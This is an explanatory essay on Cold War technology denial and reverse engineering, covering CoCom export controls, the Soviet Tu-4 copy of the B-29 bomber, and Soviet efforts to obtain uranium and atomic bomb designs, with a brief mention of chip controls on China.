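# Reverse Engineering and Technology Denial from the Cold War to AI

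## What technology denial controls and what a finished product reveals

Technology denial is a policy of keeping a rival from getting a technology or the means to make it. The United States and its allies followed this policy against the Soviet bloc for most of the Cold War. Their embargo covered weapons and dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. The Soviet Union responded by copying what it could buy, capture or steal, including an entire American bomber, the B-29, in the 1940s. The United States has since applied the same kind of policy to China, restricting its access to the chips used to train artificial intelligence models.

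An input control restricts the materials, machines, components, computing power or know-how needed to make something. Learning from outputs means working out how to make something by studying the finished product or what it produces. The classic method is reverse engineering, which means taking a product apart, physically or analytically, to recover a design good enough to build from. A state can control its inputs perfectly and still lose control of the technology if the product reveals enough. How much it reveals depends on how much of the technology is in the product itself rather than in the factory that made it, which differs for aircraft, drugs and microchips.

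### What a state can withhold

The US intelligence community's April 1982 white paper, *Soviet Acquisition of Western Technology*, defined weapons technology as the application of scientific knowledge, technical information, know-how, critical materials and keystone equipment (reprinted in Congressional Research Service 1982). A government can try to withhold any of these, along with finished goods, their components and the people who know how to make them.

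Finished goods are the easiest to recognise at a border, but withholding a computer deprives the rival only of that computer. Withholding components and materials can also limit what the rival is able to build, since a country that can design an engine may still be unable to make the alloy for it.

A production machine matters more than most other products because it makes many other things. The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), written by a task force of executives and officials advising the Pentagon, singled out "keystone" equipment, the one specialized machine that completes an otherwise general-purpose production line. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* (1987) cited precision grinders for ball bearings, which the Soviet Union had bought legally. A buyer gains real leverage from a few such machines, but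 not from a few of most other products.

Know-how is detailed knowledge of how to design and make things, and no government can recall it once it has been released. Much of it moves with the people who have it. In *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Galeev and Sastry argue that the Soviet Union suffered badly because it lacked access to foreign engineers. They treat Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, who brought such expertise to the Soviet side, as anomalies.

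### CoCom, 1949–1994

Western states coordinated their embargo through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979), the founders settled the framework in November 1949 and the committee started work on 1 January 1950. The seven original members were the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Spain joined later. Australia, whose entry the political scientist Michael Mastanduno dates to April 1989, brought the total to seventeen.

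The CIA's *COCOM Book Cable* describes COCOM as a "gentleman's agreement" that relied on exporters and governments to report their own sales. It had no treaty behind it. Delegates in Paris kept three lists, covering munitions, atomic energy, and industrial goods with military potential. Nearly all the disputes were about the industrial list, which placed some items under embargo, let members sell others in limited quantities, and let them sell the rest freely if they monitored the end use. By one estimate, the embargo covered 285 items in January 1952, during the Korean War, and 149 in 1976. When American officials reviewed an item, they assessed, among other things, whether a buyer could extract the technology from it by reverse engineering.

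A CoCom member that wanted to sell an embargoed item had to request an exception. Any other member could block the sale because decisions had to be unanimous, but the committee rejected only 31 of 1,087 requests in 1977. The United States had objected to 30 of those 31. *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (Wallerstein and Snyder, 1991) recounts that members stopped proposing exceptions for the Soviet Union after the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. In November 1993 the members agreed to disband CoCom, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. According to its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, they kept using the old lists as national controls until the new body was ready in 1996.

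### What a product shows and what it hides

A rival that gets hold of the product despite the controls can see its shape, measure its dimensions, analyze its composition in a laboratory, and run it to test its performance. The rival also learns that the design works, which the original designers had to gamble on. The National Academies panel granted that a captured device could help a rival devise countermeasures and give it confidence in a design approach. The Defense Science Board task force likewise thought that products, even without know-how, let a follower concentrate its money on the approaches that had succeeded. Knowledge that a design works is nearly impossible to embargo, and a follower can often get it from a public demonstration, without a sample.

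A finished product does not show how hot the furnace ran, the order of the production steps, how many units the factory scrapped for each good one, or what inspectors tested before it shipped. Nor does it show the tolerances, the ranges within which each dimension may vary while the part still does its job. If a shaft measures 20.01 millimetres, the original drawing may have allowed anything from 19.99 to 20.02, or twice that range, and measuring the shaft more finely will not settle which. If the copier guesses too tight a tolerance, the factory throws away good parts, and if the guess is too loose, the assembled machine wears out or seizes.

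Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by doing and that drawings and manuals do not convey. Where it is found varies by industry. The Defense Science Board's specialists judged that the critical part of jet engine technology was in design and development and that of semiconductors was in manufacturing, while the airframe group spoke of "corporate memory".

Both bodies were sceptical about copying from samples. The task force found that reverse engineering was "rarely" an effective way to discover current design and manufacturing technology. The National Academies panel thought it generally unproductive for items such as dense semiconductor chips. It noted that even when American firms set up plants in their own foreign subsidiaries, with every process detail and all the equipment available, duplicating a product in quantity took great care and considerable time. These were expert judgements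 rather than counts of cases, and many of the task force's members ran companies that stood to gain from the freer product sales it recommended.

### How reverse engineering proceeds

The US Army copies its own spare parts when a sole supplier charges too much for them. The Department of Defense's *US Army Reverse Engineering Handbook* (2006) gives the procedure in detail, and with series production added at the end it runs roughly like this:

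1. Obtain samples, several if possible, because analysis may destroy some. New ones are best, since engineers can hardly set tolerances from worn parts. Collect manuals, parts lists and sales brochures as well.
2. Test the item whole and photograph it. Record clearances, torque values and any other measurement that will vanish once it is in pieces.
3. Dismantle it. Bag and tag each piece, look for makers' marks, and take a sample of the grease before cleaning anything.
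4. Measure the parts and analyse their materials and circuits.
5. Redraw the item, in drawings complete enough for a manufacturer to reproduce it.
6. Find suppliers. Some pieces will be standard parts that anyone can buy. Each of the others raises the question of copying all over again.
7. Work out the economics of production, then build prototypes and test them. Tests to failure, under overload, fatigue, vibration and heat, are the most convincing evidence that the copy is equivalent.
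8. Produce in series.

Even the Army permits reverse engineering only after every other way of getting the data has failed. The Army can also draw new parts from inventory and buy standard components from American industry, while a country under embargo may have one damaged sample and no supplier for half the pieces. Heat Treat Today, a trade publication, says the more critical difficulties are in manufacture, assembly and qualification testing, which come after the drawings are finished.

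Input controls therefore affect reverse engineering mostly in its last three steps. A full set of stolen drawings saves engineers the measuring and redrawing, but someone still has to supply the alloy, run the machine tools and train the workforce. How well a country manages these steps depends on its absorptive capacity, the ability of a firm or economy to understand, reproduce, spread and improve technology from outside.

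### What copying costs and how long it takes

The economists Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner published the first empirical study of the subject, *Imitation Costs and Patents*, in 1981. They gathered data on 48 new products from firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Competitors had already imitated 34 of the products, and the innovating firms estimated the cost and time of imitating the other 14. Imitation cost covered everything from applied research to plant, equipment and marketing start-up. Imitation time ran from the start of the imitator's research to the day its version went on sale. Mansfield later summarised the method and results in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*.

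On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long. At that rate, a copier would need a little over four years to reproduce a product that took its inventor six.

The ratios varied widely around these averages. The cost ratio was below 0.40 or above 0.90 for about half the products, and the time ratio was below 0.40 or above 1.00 for about half, so some copies took longer than the original. For about one product in seven, imitation was no cheaper than innovation. Mansfield often attributed this to the innovator's superior know-how, which patents do not disclose and outsiders cannot easily obtain.

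Drugs were at the other extreme. Firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitating a prescription drug by about 30 percent, against about 7 percent in electronics and machinery. Competitors could often work out a new drug's composition cheaply and quickly, so drug firms relied on patents where firms in other industries could rely on factory secrecy. Even so, competitors imitated 60 percent of the successful patented innovations in the whole sample within four years.

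How far this applies to states is uncertain. The firms were major companies in the American Northeast that imitated legally and drew on the same suppliers and pool of engineers as the innovator. An embargo removes those advantages, which should raise both ratios. But a hostile state can steal documents and ignore patents, which the study's imitators had to pay to invent around. The figures are a fair starting point for estimating how much a product helps a competent follower, but they would be a poor forecast for any particular weapon.

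### Prevention, delay and added cost

Technology denial can aim at prevention, delay or added cost. Prevention means that the rival never gets the technology, and delay means that it gets it later. Added cost means that the rival gets it, perhaps even on time, but has to divert money and engineers from other uses. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, point out that whether CoCom succeeded depends on which of these aims it is judged by. It helps to fix the aim in advance, because otherwise a defender of controls can retreat from prevention to delay, and then to cost, as the evidence comes in. Cost is the hardest of the three to judge, because the denying side also loses sales and quarrels with its allies.

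Delay at least has a unit. The lag is the time between the leader's first use of a technology and the follower's use of an equivalent. For a follower that copies, it has two parts:

Lag = time to obtain a sample + time to copy it

Generations behind = lag ÷ the leader's renewal cycle

The renewal cycle is the time between the leader's new models. In this invented example, the follower copies every new model, taking one year to get a sample and four years to copy it. Only the renewal cycle differs between the two columns.

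| | Leader renews every 2 years | Leader renews every 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| Time to obtain a sample | 1 year | 1 year |
| Time to copy | 4 years | 4 years |
| Lag | 5 years | 5 years |
| Generations behind, on average | 2.5 | about 0.6 |
| Follower matches the newest model | never | 3 years in every 8 |

A copy that takes four years to make is almost harmless to the fast leader. When it appears in year five, the leader is already using its year-four model, and the gap then alternates between two and three generations for as long as both keep going. The same copy is a serious threat to the slow leader, because it matches the leader's best model from year five until year eight.

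An embargo on finished goods can lengthen the first part of the lag, and controls on machines, materials and know-how can lengthen the second. If such controls add three years to the copying, the lag becomes eight years, which is four generations behind the fast leader and one behind the slow one. The slow leader gains more, because its rival can no longer match the current model, which the fast leader's rival could never do. Wallerstein and Snyder make the general point about NATO, which chose in the early 1950s to rely on better weapons instead of more of them. They argue that such a strategy needs both denial and a steady supply of new generations.

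The arithmetic leaves out how many copies the follower can make. It also measures the gap in generations, and being a generation behind doesn't always matter. A country two generations behind in nuclear weapons can still destroy a city. The Soviet Union trailed the United States technologically from the 1970s on, as Lind and Mastanduno note, but remained a dangerous military rival.

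## The Soviet copy of the B-29 bomber, 1944–1954

In June 1945 the Soviet Union set out to copy the Boeing B-29 Superfortress, the most modern bomber of the Second World War. CoCom did not exist yet, and the two countries were still allies. The United States had hindered Soviet copying mainly by refusing to hand over the finished aircraft. The copy, the Tupolev Tu-4, first flew less than two years later and went into service in 1949.

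Much of what historians know about the project comes from Leonid Kerber, a specialist in radio and navigation equipment who worked beside the chief designer, Andrei Tupolev. Kerber later wrote an unofficial biography of Tupolev that first circulated in the underground press. Von Hardesty, a curator at the National Air and Space Museum in Washington, interviewed Kerber in 1991 and relied largely on Kerber's writings for Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*. Kerber was hardly a neutral witness, so the parts of the story that depend on Tupolev's cleverness call for caution.

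### The refused requests

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009), the B-29 programme cost about $3 billion, more than the Manhattan Project. The crew worked in pressurised compartments, which ruled out large openings for the guns, so gunners aimed through sights linked to analogue computers that steered guns in remote turrets.

The Soviet air force had no bomber comparable to the B-29. The war against Germany had called for fighters and ground-attack aircraft. By the spring of 1945 the Soviets had as many as 15,000 operational aircraft, but by one estimate only 32 were serviceable four-engined bombers, all of them Pe-8s, which were outdated and unreliable.

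Moscow had been asking for American heavy bombers since 1941, when a Soviet mission tried to get the B-17, the B-29's smaller predecessor. General Henry Arnold of the US Army Air Forces opposed the transfer. According to the website Aviation of World War II, the Americans argued that they had only 40 B-17s in service on 1 August 1941 and that the aircraft carried secret equipment, above all bombsights. The Soviets then asked three times for heavy bombers under Lend-Lease, the American programme for supplying friendly nations. Washington refused each time, though it freely sent medium bombers, fighters and transports. In 1943 Soviet officials slipped the B-29 into a long list of other aircraft they wanted. This amused the Lend-Lease staff, but the Soviets did not get the bomber. The Americans ignored a later request for 120 B-29s.

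Information about the aircraft still reached the Soviet Union. Soviet intelligence collected manuals, photographs and stolen technical papers, and the American flying ace Eddie Rickenbacker talked openly about the new bomber on a wartime visit. *Tu-4 BULL*, a reference page from the Federation of American Scientists, includes in its list of Western estimates a post-war defector's claim that the Soviets held partial sets of blueprints as early as 1943. But the copying began only after complete aircraft arrived.

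### Three bombers and a wreck

The B-29 flew its first combat mission on 5 June 1944, against Bangkok, and the Soviet Union had one of the bombers eight weeks later. On 29 July Captain Howard Jarrell, returning from a raid on Manchuria with electrical trouble and a radio that could not transmit, landed a B-29 named Ramp Tramp at Vladivostok. He expected the Soviets to refuel it and send him home. An unsigned history on the website Weapons and Warfare dates the landing to 20 July and attributes it to anti-aircraft fire that had knocked out two engines. In August a second crew got lost in cloud and baled out over Soviet territory, and their aircraft crashed in the hills near Khabarovsk. Two more B-29s, the General H. H. Arnold Special and Ding Hao!, landed intact in November.

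The Soviet Union had signed a neutrality pact with Japan in 1941, so it interned the American crews and aircraft that came down in its Far East. Stalin was still fighting Germany and did not want to give Japan a pretext for attacking Vladivostok. The Soviets quietly let the airmen out through Iran and kept the bombers.

Washington hardly objected. Smithsonian magazine attributes this to the priority the US government gave to good relations with Moscow. According to Weapons and Warfare, the Americans also reasoned that three aircraft would add little to Soviet strength, and did not believe that Soviet industry could copy them. But the bombers were more valuable as samples to copy than as additions to the Soviet fleet. The Soviets returned a B-29 and its crew that landed in late August 1945, after the pact had lapsed.

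Soviet naval pilots learned to fly the interned aircraft without instructors. Lieutenant Colonel Semyon Reidel, a test pilot who knew English, worked through manuals found on board, and his team used a dictionary to relabel every switch. They flew the B-29 Ramp Tramp on 9 January 1945. The navy's commander was awestruck and sent Moscow a report on the alloys, pressurised cabins, remote-controlled guns, engines and radar, all of which he thought Soviet industry was incapable of producing.

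### Stalin's order and the cancelled Samolet 64

Tupolev was already designing a long-range bomber, the Samolet 64 ("Aircraft 64"). Its planned range was 6,500 km with a bomb load of 4,000 kg, and Tupolev thought it could beat the B-29 on both range and payload. By 1945 it was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment.

In early summer 1945 Stalin summoned Tupolev, who brought an album of colour drawings of the Samolet 64, but Stalin wanted to talk about the B-29. On 22 June the government launched a programme to copy the B-29 within two years and cancelled the 64. Tupolev thought that copying was foolhardy, but he had spent years as a prisoner on an absurd charge of selling an aircraft design to Germany and was in no position to argue.

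Stalin insisted on an exact copy. This had a practical advantage, because the parts of an aircraft constrain one another. A heavier pump needs a stronger bracket, and the wing must lift the extra weight of both. If hundreds of suppliers had each improved their own part, somebody would have had to redesign the whole aircraft around the improvements. Copying exactly let Tupolev reuse the compromises Boeing's engineers had already worked out, without having to know the reason for each one.

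### Taking the aircraft apart and drawing it

Tupolev used each of the three flyable bombers for a different purpose. His engineers dismantled the General H. H. Arnold Special in the only hangar at Moscow's Central Airfield large enough to hold it. They kept Ding Hao! intact on the ground so that they could check how the parts fitted together. Ramp Tramp continued to fly, for performance data and crew training. The wreck from Khabarovsk provided spare parts.

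The work began in July 1945. Teams broke the aircraft down into assemblies and then into single pieces. They numbered, measured, weighed, photographed and described each piece and analysed its materials. Each piece then went to a design team to work out how to reproduce it. Plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants caused particular trouble because the Soviet chemical industry was far behind the American.

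The count came to about 105,000 parts. Smithsonian magazine says a thousand draughtsmen made 40,000 detailed drawings. CBS News' *'Piece By Piece'*, a report on the 2001 release of the same research, also gives 105,000 parts and 40,000 drawings. Some accounts give 105,000 as the number of drawings too, almost certainly by mistake.

Soviet engineers could not copy the B-29's aluminium skin by measurement alone. Its standard thickness was 1/16 of an inch (1.5875 mm), which Soviet mills could not produce because they rolled metric sheet. Using the next thicker sheet everywhere would have made the aircraft too heavy, and using thinner sheet everywhere would have made it too weak. A uniform 1.8 mm skin, for example, would have weighed 13 per cent more than Boeing's. The engineers therefore calculated how strong each part had to be and chose sheet between 0.8 and 1.8 mm thick accordingly. Some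 areas were stronger than the original, and the finished bomber weighed only about one per cent more than a B-29.

Calculations like these require knowing what load each part carries, which cannot be found by measuring the part. Tupolev's bureau could do them because it had been designing large aircraft since before the war. A country without such engineers might have learned much less from the same three bombers.

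### Organising 900 suppliers

The programme involved 64 design bureaus and over 900 factories and research institutes. To avoid chasing each supplier himself, Tupolev had every ministry name one official, often a deputy minister, who was responsible for its deliveries. Anyone who missed a deadline had to explain it to Lavrentiy Beria, the former head of the secret police, who supervised the programme for Stalin. For each part on order, a dispatcher filled out four cards, one each for Tupolev, the aviation ministry, the ministry responsible for the part and the factory. An exhibition on two floors of the design bureau showed the state of every major component and named the person responsible for any delay.

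People on the Tu-4 programme worked 12 to 14 hours a day, and in the worst periods some had one day off a month. The programme's speed shows what a dictatorship could do when it put one project ahead of nearly everything else. Few of the firms in Mansfield's study of imitation could have demanded such hours, so that speed is a poor guide to how fast an ordinary competitor could copy a complicated product.

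### What the Soviets copied, replaced and bought

The Soviet copy used Boeing's airframe design, except that its sheet metal came in metric thicknesses. It also copied the B-29's remote fire-control system, which Western observers considered the part furthest beyond Soviet ability. The system needed intricate switches and circuits that Soviet industry had never made, but a team under I. I. Toropov reproduced it, which amazed Tupolev.

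Tupolev used Arkadiy Shvetsov's 2,300-horsepower ASh-73TK engine in place of the B-29's 2,200-horsepower Wright R-3350. Shvetsov could supply it because the Soviet Union had bought a licence in the 1930s to build an earlier Wright engine and had been developing the design ever since. The Soviet engine still copied its most demanding parts from the American one, including, according to FAS, the turbocompressor, magneto and heat-resistant bearings.

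The Tu-4 carried 23 mm cannon in place of the B-29's .50-calibre machine guns, so the Soviets had to redesign the turrets. Its radio was a later American model, of a type they already knew from Lend-Lease B-25 bombers. They left out the B-29's identification set, which identified an aircraft as friendly to American forces, because they had no use for it.

Soviet industry could not make tyres large enough for the bomber, so agents looked for them on the war-surplus market in the West. In 1946 the Soviet government also tried to buy B-29 wheels, tyres and brake assemblies, according to *An American in Moscow*, an article from Ingenium, Canada's national science museums. Yet the Soviets managed to copy the fire-control computer, which was far more complex than a tyre. An American official choosing what to withhold in 1945 would probably have expected the computer to be harder to copy. But it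 had a small number of intricate parts that a gifted team could build with enough time, whereas large tyres required factory equipment the Soviet Union did not have.

### Did they copy the flaws?

Tupolev's team reproduced even a repair patch in the B-29's fuselage and the exact shade of its interior paint. Kerber told Hardesty that this was a precaution, because Beria's police could not judge a turbocharger but could see whether a patch was missing, and nobody wanted to be charged with disobeying Stalin. Tupolev departed from the original where it mattered, in the skin, engines and guns, in several cases with Stalin's permission. The popular story that his men were so frightened of Stalin that they copied everything, down to the flak damage in the wings, is an exaggeration.

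Early B-29s and early Tu-4s were both notorious for engine fires. "Our engines caught on fire as well as the American ones," Vladimir Rigmant, the director of the Tupolev Museum, told an audience in 2001. CBS News counts such troubles among the flaws that the Soviets copied. But the Tu-4 used Shvetsov's engine, so most of the engine's faults cannot have come from Boeing's aircraft. More likely, both countries rushed a very powerful new engine into service and ran into similar problems. The copied turbocompressors may have contributed, but these accounts don't establish whether they did.

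### The misjudgement at Tushino

The West had some warning in November 1946, when a German newspaper reported that the Soviets were copying the B-29. Most aviation experts dismissed the report because they thought Soviet industry was too backward to copy the plane, and the Soviet attempt to buy B-29 wheels and brakes astonished many of them.

On 3 August 1947 the Soviets invited foreign military attachés to an air show at Tushino, near Moscow. Three large bombers flew over at about 600 feet. The attachés took them for the three interned B-29s because they looked the same and the number matched. A fourth aircraft followed, the Tu-70, an airliner that no American factory had built. The observers concluded that if the Soviets could build this aircraft, they must have built the three bombers too.

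The conclusion was correct, but the Tu-70 was weak evidence for it. Tupolev's bureau had joined its own fuselage to the wings and tail of the dismantled General H. H. Arnold Special, and the aircraft first flew in November 1946, six months before the first Tu-4. The attachés had therefore been persuaded by an aircraft made partly from a real B-29, after explaining away the three actual copies. Aeroflot, the Soviet airline, had too few passengers to need such a large airliner, and the Tu-70 never went into production.

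Their mistake was understandable. From the ground a good copy looks exactly like the original, and seeing three aircraft fly is little evidence that a factory can make three hundred. By the early 1950s American analysts sometimes made the opposite mistake and overestimated production. The CIA's *Production of TU-4 Aircraft at Aircraft Plant No. 22 in Kazan* (1952) included an informant's sighting of about 70 Tu-4s on the factory airfield, with a comment that this was roughly a month's output. The plant's actual peak was about 15 a month.

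### Production and service

The Kazan plant received its drawings in April 1946 and completed the first bomber on 28 February 1947. Nikolai Rybko took it up on 19 May, in front of thousands of workers who had crowded to the edge of the airfield. Quantity took much longer. Nuclear Companion, a website on nuclear weapons history, reproduces a table that the Russian writer Nikolay Yakubovich compiled from the Russian State Archive of the Economy:

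| Year | Tu-4s built at all three plants |
|---|---|
| 1948 | 17 |
| 1949 | 161 |
| 1950 | 312 |
| 1951 | 421 |
| 1952 | 368 |
| 1953 | 17 |
| Total | 1,296 |

Most accounts give a much lower total, of 845 to 850, which is hard to reconcile with the factory figures. The Kazan plant's successor company reports 644 aircraft, and estimates for the Kuibyshev plant come to about 480. Together these exceed 1,100, without counting the third plant, in Moscow. Smithsonian magazine describes its figure of 845 as the size of the fleet during the Korean War, so the lower number may have begun as a count of aircraft in service and later been repeated as a production total. That explanation is a guess, but the factory figures favour the higher total. If the higher total is correct, a Western estimate of up to 1,300 by 1954, which FAS lists alongside a Russian figure of 847, was about right.

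The informant at Kazan also said that some aircraft left the assembly shop unfinished, and that workers fitted their engines, guns and landing gear in the open air. The CIA suggested that parts were in short supply or that the plant could not keep to its schedule. Soviet factories had built 33,000 Il-2s, a simple ground-attack aircraft, with largely unskilled labour. The Tu-4 needed accurate work from hundreds of suppliers at once, which the drawings could not provide.

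On early Tu-4s, propellers ran out of control, the de-icing failed and the landing gear jammed. When one plane caught fire in the air, the pilot ordered his crew to jump. Nine of the eleven had jumped by the time the fire went out, and the pilot then landed the plane. Flight testing continued through 1949. By 1950 the Soviets had nine regiments with 32 bombers each.

Range was the one defect that testing could not fix. The Tu-4 could fly 5,400 km with three tonnes of bombs and 3,580 km with nine. From Soviet bases it could reach Europe, the Near East, North Africa and Japan, but an aircraft sent to Chicago or New York could not have returned. Soviet planners wanted a bomber that could reach America, but they had copied one that the United States built to bomb Japan from bases in Asia and the Pacific. A few Tu-4s received equipment for refuelling in the air, but most never did.

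On 18 October 1951 a Tu-4 dropped an atomic bomb near Semipalatinsk, the first Soviet air drop of a nuclear weapon. By then American B-29s were taking losses over Korea, which confirmed Soviet planners' suspicion that jets had made the bomber obsolete. Soviet factories still built about three-fifths of all Tu-4s in 1951 and 1952. The jet-powered Tu-16 began to replace the Tu-4 in 1954.

### The lag, and what copying saved

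The Tu-4 entered regular service in 1949, about five years after the B-29 entered combat in June 1944. Other milestones show a similar lag.

| Milestone | B-29 | Tu-4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flight | September 1942 | May 1947 | 4 years 8 months |
| Entry into combat or service | June 1944 | 1949 | about 5 years |
| First drop of an atomic bomb | August 1945 | October 1951 | 6 years 2 months |

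Obtaining a sample took less than two months of those five years. Nearly eleven more months passed between Jarrell's landing and Stalin's order, while the navy tested the aircraft and Tupolev worked on his own design. Engineers then got a copy into the air in 23 months, which was very fast. It took at least another 19 months after the first flight, and perhaps as many as 31, to produce a bomber that regiments could use. The same stage took the Americans about 20 months with the B-29. Copying let the Soviets skip most of the design work, but it did not help them much with debugging and series production.

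The American refusals did little to keep the design secret, because the United States was using the B-29 in a war beside Soviet territory, where some were bound to come down. But the refusals did keep the Soviet Union from getting the aircraft in large numbers. A delivery of 120 B-29s in 1944 or 1945, with spares and instructors, would have given Stalin a strategic bomber force about four years before he had one.

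How much time copying saved depends on when Tupolev's Samolet 64 would have been ready. Ingenium reports that the Soviet bomber command did not expect a long-range bomber of native design in service until the early 1950s. The Tu-4 entered service in 1949, which implies that copying saved perhaps two or three years. Tupolev would have disputed this estimate, but his aircraft was still only a design, and designs tend to overstate range and payload. It was also short of the instruments and electronics that the B-29 supplied. The most attractive alternative was probably to put copied electronics into Tupolev's own airframe, but Stalin ruled this out because he feared endless modifications.

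The Soviets gave up an aircraft that, on paper, could fly about 1,100 km farther with an extra tonne of bombs. It still could not have made a return trip to the United States, and it would have been obsolete almost immediately if it had arrived in 1951 or 1952. The copy looks like the better choice, mainly because it came early enough to be useful for a few years.

Air & Space Forces Magazine goes further and argues that without the Tu-4 the Soviet Union could not have delivered its nuclear weapons for many years. That seems too strong. The Tu-16 was entering service in 1954, less than three years after the Semipalatinsk drop, and a Soviet-designed piston-engined bomber might have been able to carry the weapons sooner. The claim is more plausible if the Tu-16 depended on experience with the Tu-4.

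### The case for a modernised industry

Both magazines make the broader argument that the bomber was a stopgap and the lasting gain was an aircraft industry that had learned to build complicated machines. Air & Space Forces Magazine says the Tu-4 modernized the whole industry, down to the humblest parts supplier. Hundreds of factories had to master new alloys, plastics, electronics and standards of accuracy, and thousands of workers learned new skills. In the previous section's terms, the project raised the country's absorptive capacity, which a better embargo on finished aircraft could not have reversed.

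The later history of the three Tu-4 plants supports this. Kazan went straight to building the Tu-16 in 1953, the Moscow plant began building the four-jet M-4 in 1954, and Kuibyshev started on the Tu-95, a true intercontinental bomber, in 1955. For the Soviet space programme, Sergei Korolev also adopted Tupolev's way of holding ministries to account.

It is harder to say how much of this the copying caused. Stalin was spending heavily on aviation after the war anyway, and building a Soviet-designed bomber of similar complexity would have forced the same factories to learn many of the same things, though later and with more mistakes. Even Smithsonian magazine, which admires the project, acknowledges that Soviet technology remained inferior. The argument that copying mattered is most convincing for the suppliers. Tupolev's bureau could have designed a large airframe without American help, but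 a maker of switches or instruments that had never seen a modern one gained a great deal from having a working example and an order to match it.

The Tu-4 and the jets that followed it prompted the United States to spend more on air defences in the 1950s, including the Nike anti-aircraft missile and radar-guided guns. The Soviets also passed some Tu-4s on to China, giving it its first credible bomber force. The Chinese air force flew the last of them until 1988.

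## Uranium, jet engines and a guided missile, 1943–1962

Soviet engineers built the Tu-4 by copying three complete B-29s, but they never had an American atomic bomb to take apart. The United States kept the bomb to itself and tried to gain control of the uranium that any rival would need. The Soviet Union did obtain jet engines, which Britain sold it in 1946 and 1947, and pieces of an American missile, which China handed over in 1958.

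### Buying up the world's uranium

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb. He began by finding out where the world's uranium was. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), his staff read tens of thousands of documents, most in foreign languages, and compiled information on more than fifty countries.

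In June 1944 the United States and Britain created the Combined Development Trust, with Groves as chairman, to buy what the survey had found. To avoid questions from Congress, the Manhattan Project moved tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account. According to Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program*, the Trust bought 3.44 million pounds (about 1,560 tonnes) of uranium oxide ore from the Belgian Congo in 1944. The next year Belgium granted the Trust exclusive rights to the output of the Congo's Shinkolobwe mine, and Brazil and the Netherlands agreed to deny the Soviet Union their supplies.

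In December 1945 Groves sent the Secretary of War a secret report, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* (1945). He estimated that the Trust's countries controlled 97% of current uranium output. He judged Russian resources "far inferior" and thought the Soviets probably could not use them "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

The 97% offered limited protection, because a rival needed only a small share of world output. Groves assumed in the same report that an atomic project needed a working stock of about 100 tons, and the Trust had bought more than ten times that from the Congo in one year. He conceded that complete control of the world's deposits was impossible. He also estimated that Russia and Argentina held 65% of the low-grade ore that a country might develop in ten years or more if it ignored the cost, which Stalin was willing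 to do.

Groves nevertheless expected a long monopoly, and usually spoke of up to twenty years. On 11 December 1945 he told a public meeting in Washington that the bomb was a problem for "our grandchildren". In 1948 he argued in the Saturday Evening Post that the Soviet Union had too little precision industry, too little technical skill and too few scientists to come close to repeating the American achievement. His forecast therefore depended on weak Soviet industry as well as poor Soviet ore.

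Many scientists disagreed. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime research, had warned in September 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. An early post-war analysis in the archive of ICAAD, a human rights organisation, likewise credited the Soviet Union with enough scientific talent to repeat the research. Its author thought the real hurdles were designing the bomb and engineering the plants that made its explosive material, but by then the Soviets already had the design.

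### Ore for the first Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union was short of uranium in 1945, partly because its geologists had done little prospecting. Stalin knew something about the Trust's activities from Donald Maclean, a Soviet agent at the British Embassy in Washington.

The first large find was in Germany, where Soviet physicists following the Red Army in the spring of 1945 tracked down roughly 100 tonnes of uranium oxide, about the minimum stock that Groves had assumed. They might have found far more, but American troops had just removed some 1,100 tons of ore from what would become the Soviet zone.

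In the first years, most of the ore came from mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Tajikistan and Kazakhstan also had promising deposits, but they were so remote that the Soviets needed years to build the infrastructure. By 1948, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the mines were producing enough for industrial-scale work.

The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, which forms when uranium absorbs neutrons in a reactor. Making plutonium takes a great deal of uranium. The first Soviet experimental reactor, which started in December 1946, held nearly 50 tonnes, and the first production reactor, which started in June 1948, held about 150. The Soviets tested the bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test, which was much closer to Bush and Conant's estimate than to Groves's.

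### Spies, the Smyth Report and Soviet work

After Hiroshima every government knew that an atomic bomb could work. That made a bomb programme a safer investment, though it didn't help anyone design a bomb. The Soviet Union had run a small programme under the physicist Igor Kurchatov since 1943, and two weeks after Hiroshima Stalin put Lavrentiy Beria in charge of a far larger one.

The US government published the Smyth Report, its account of the Manhattan Project, on 12 August 1945. A Soviet publisher brought out 30,000 copies in Russian early the next year. In the report, the physicist Henry Smyth explained in general terms which methods of making plutonium and enriched uranium had succeeded. He left out the design of the bomb and much of the chemistry and metallurgy. Soviet planners could therefore see which methods were worth funding, but still had to work out how to make them work.

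The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in 1949, was a close copy of an American design obtained by spies. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, before the Americans had tested it. Soviet physicists had ideas for a better bomb, but Beria and Kurchatov preferred a design that had already worked, much as Stalin had preferred the B-29 to Tupolev's own bomber. In 1951 the Soviets tested a lighter and more powerful design of their own.

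Even with this information, the Soviets needed uranium, pure graphite for the reactors and a plant to separate plutonium. Soviet workers, many of them prisoners, dug the mines and built the factories. Kurchatov's physicists also repeated many of the measurements, since the stolen figures might be wrong or deliberately misleading.

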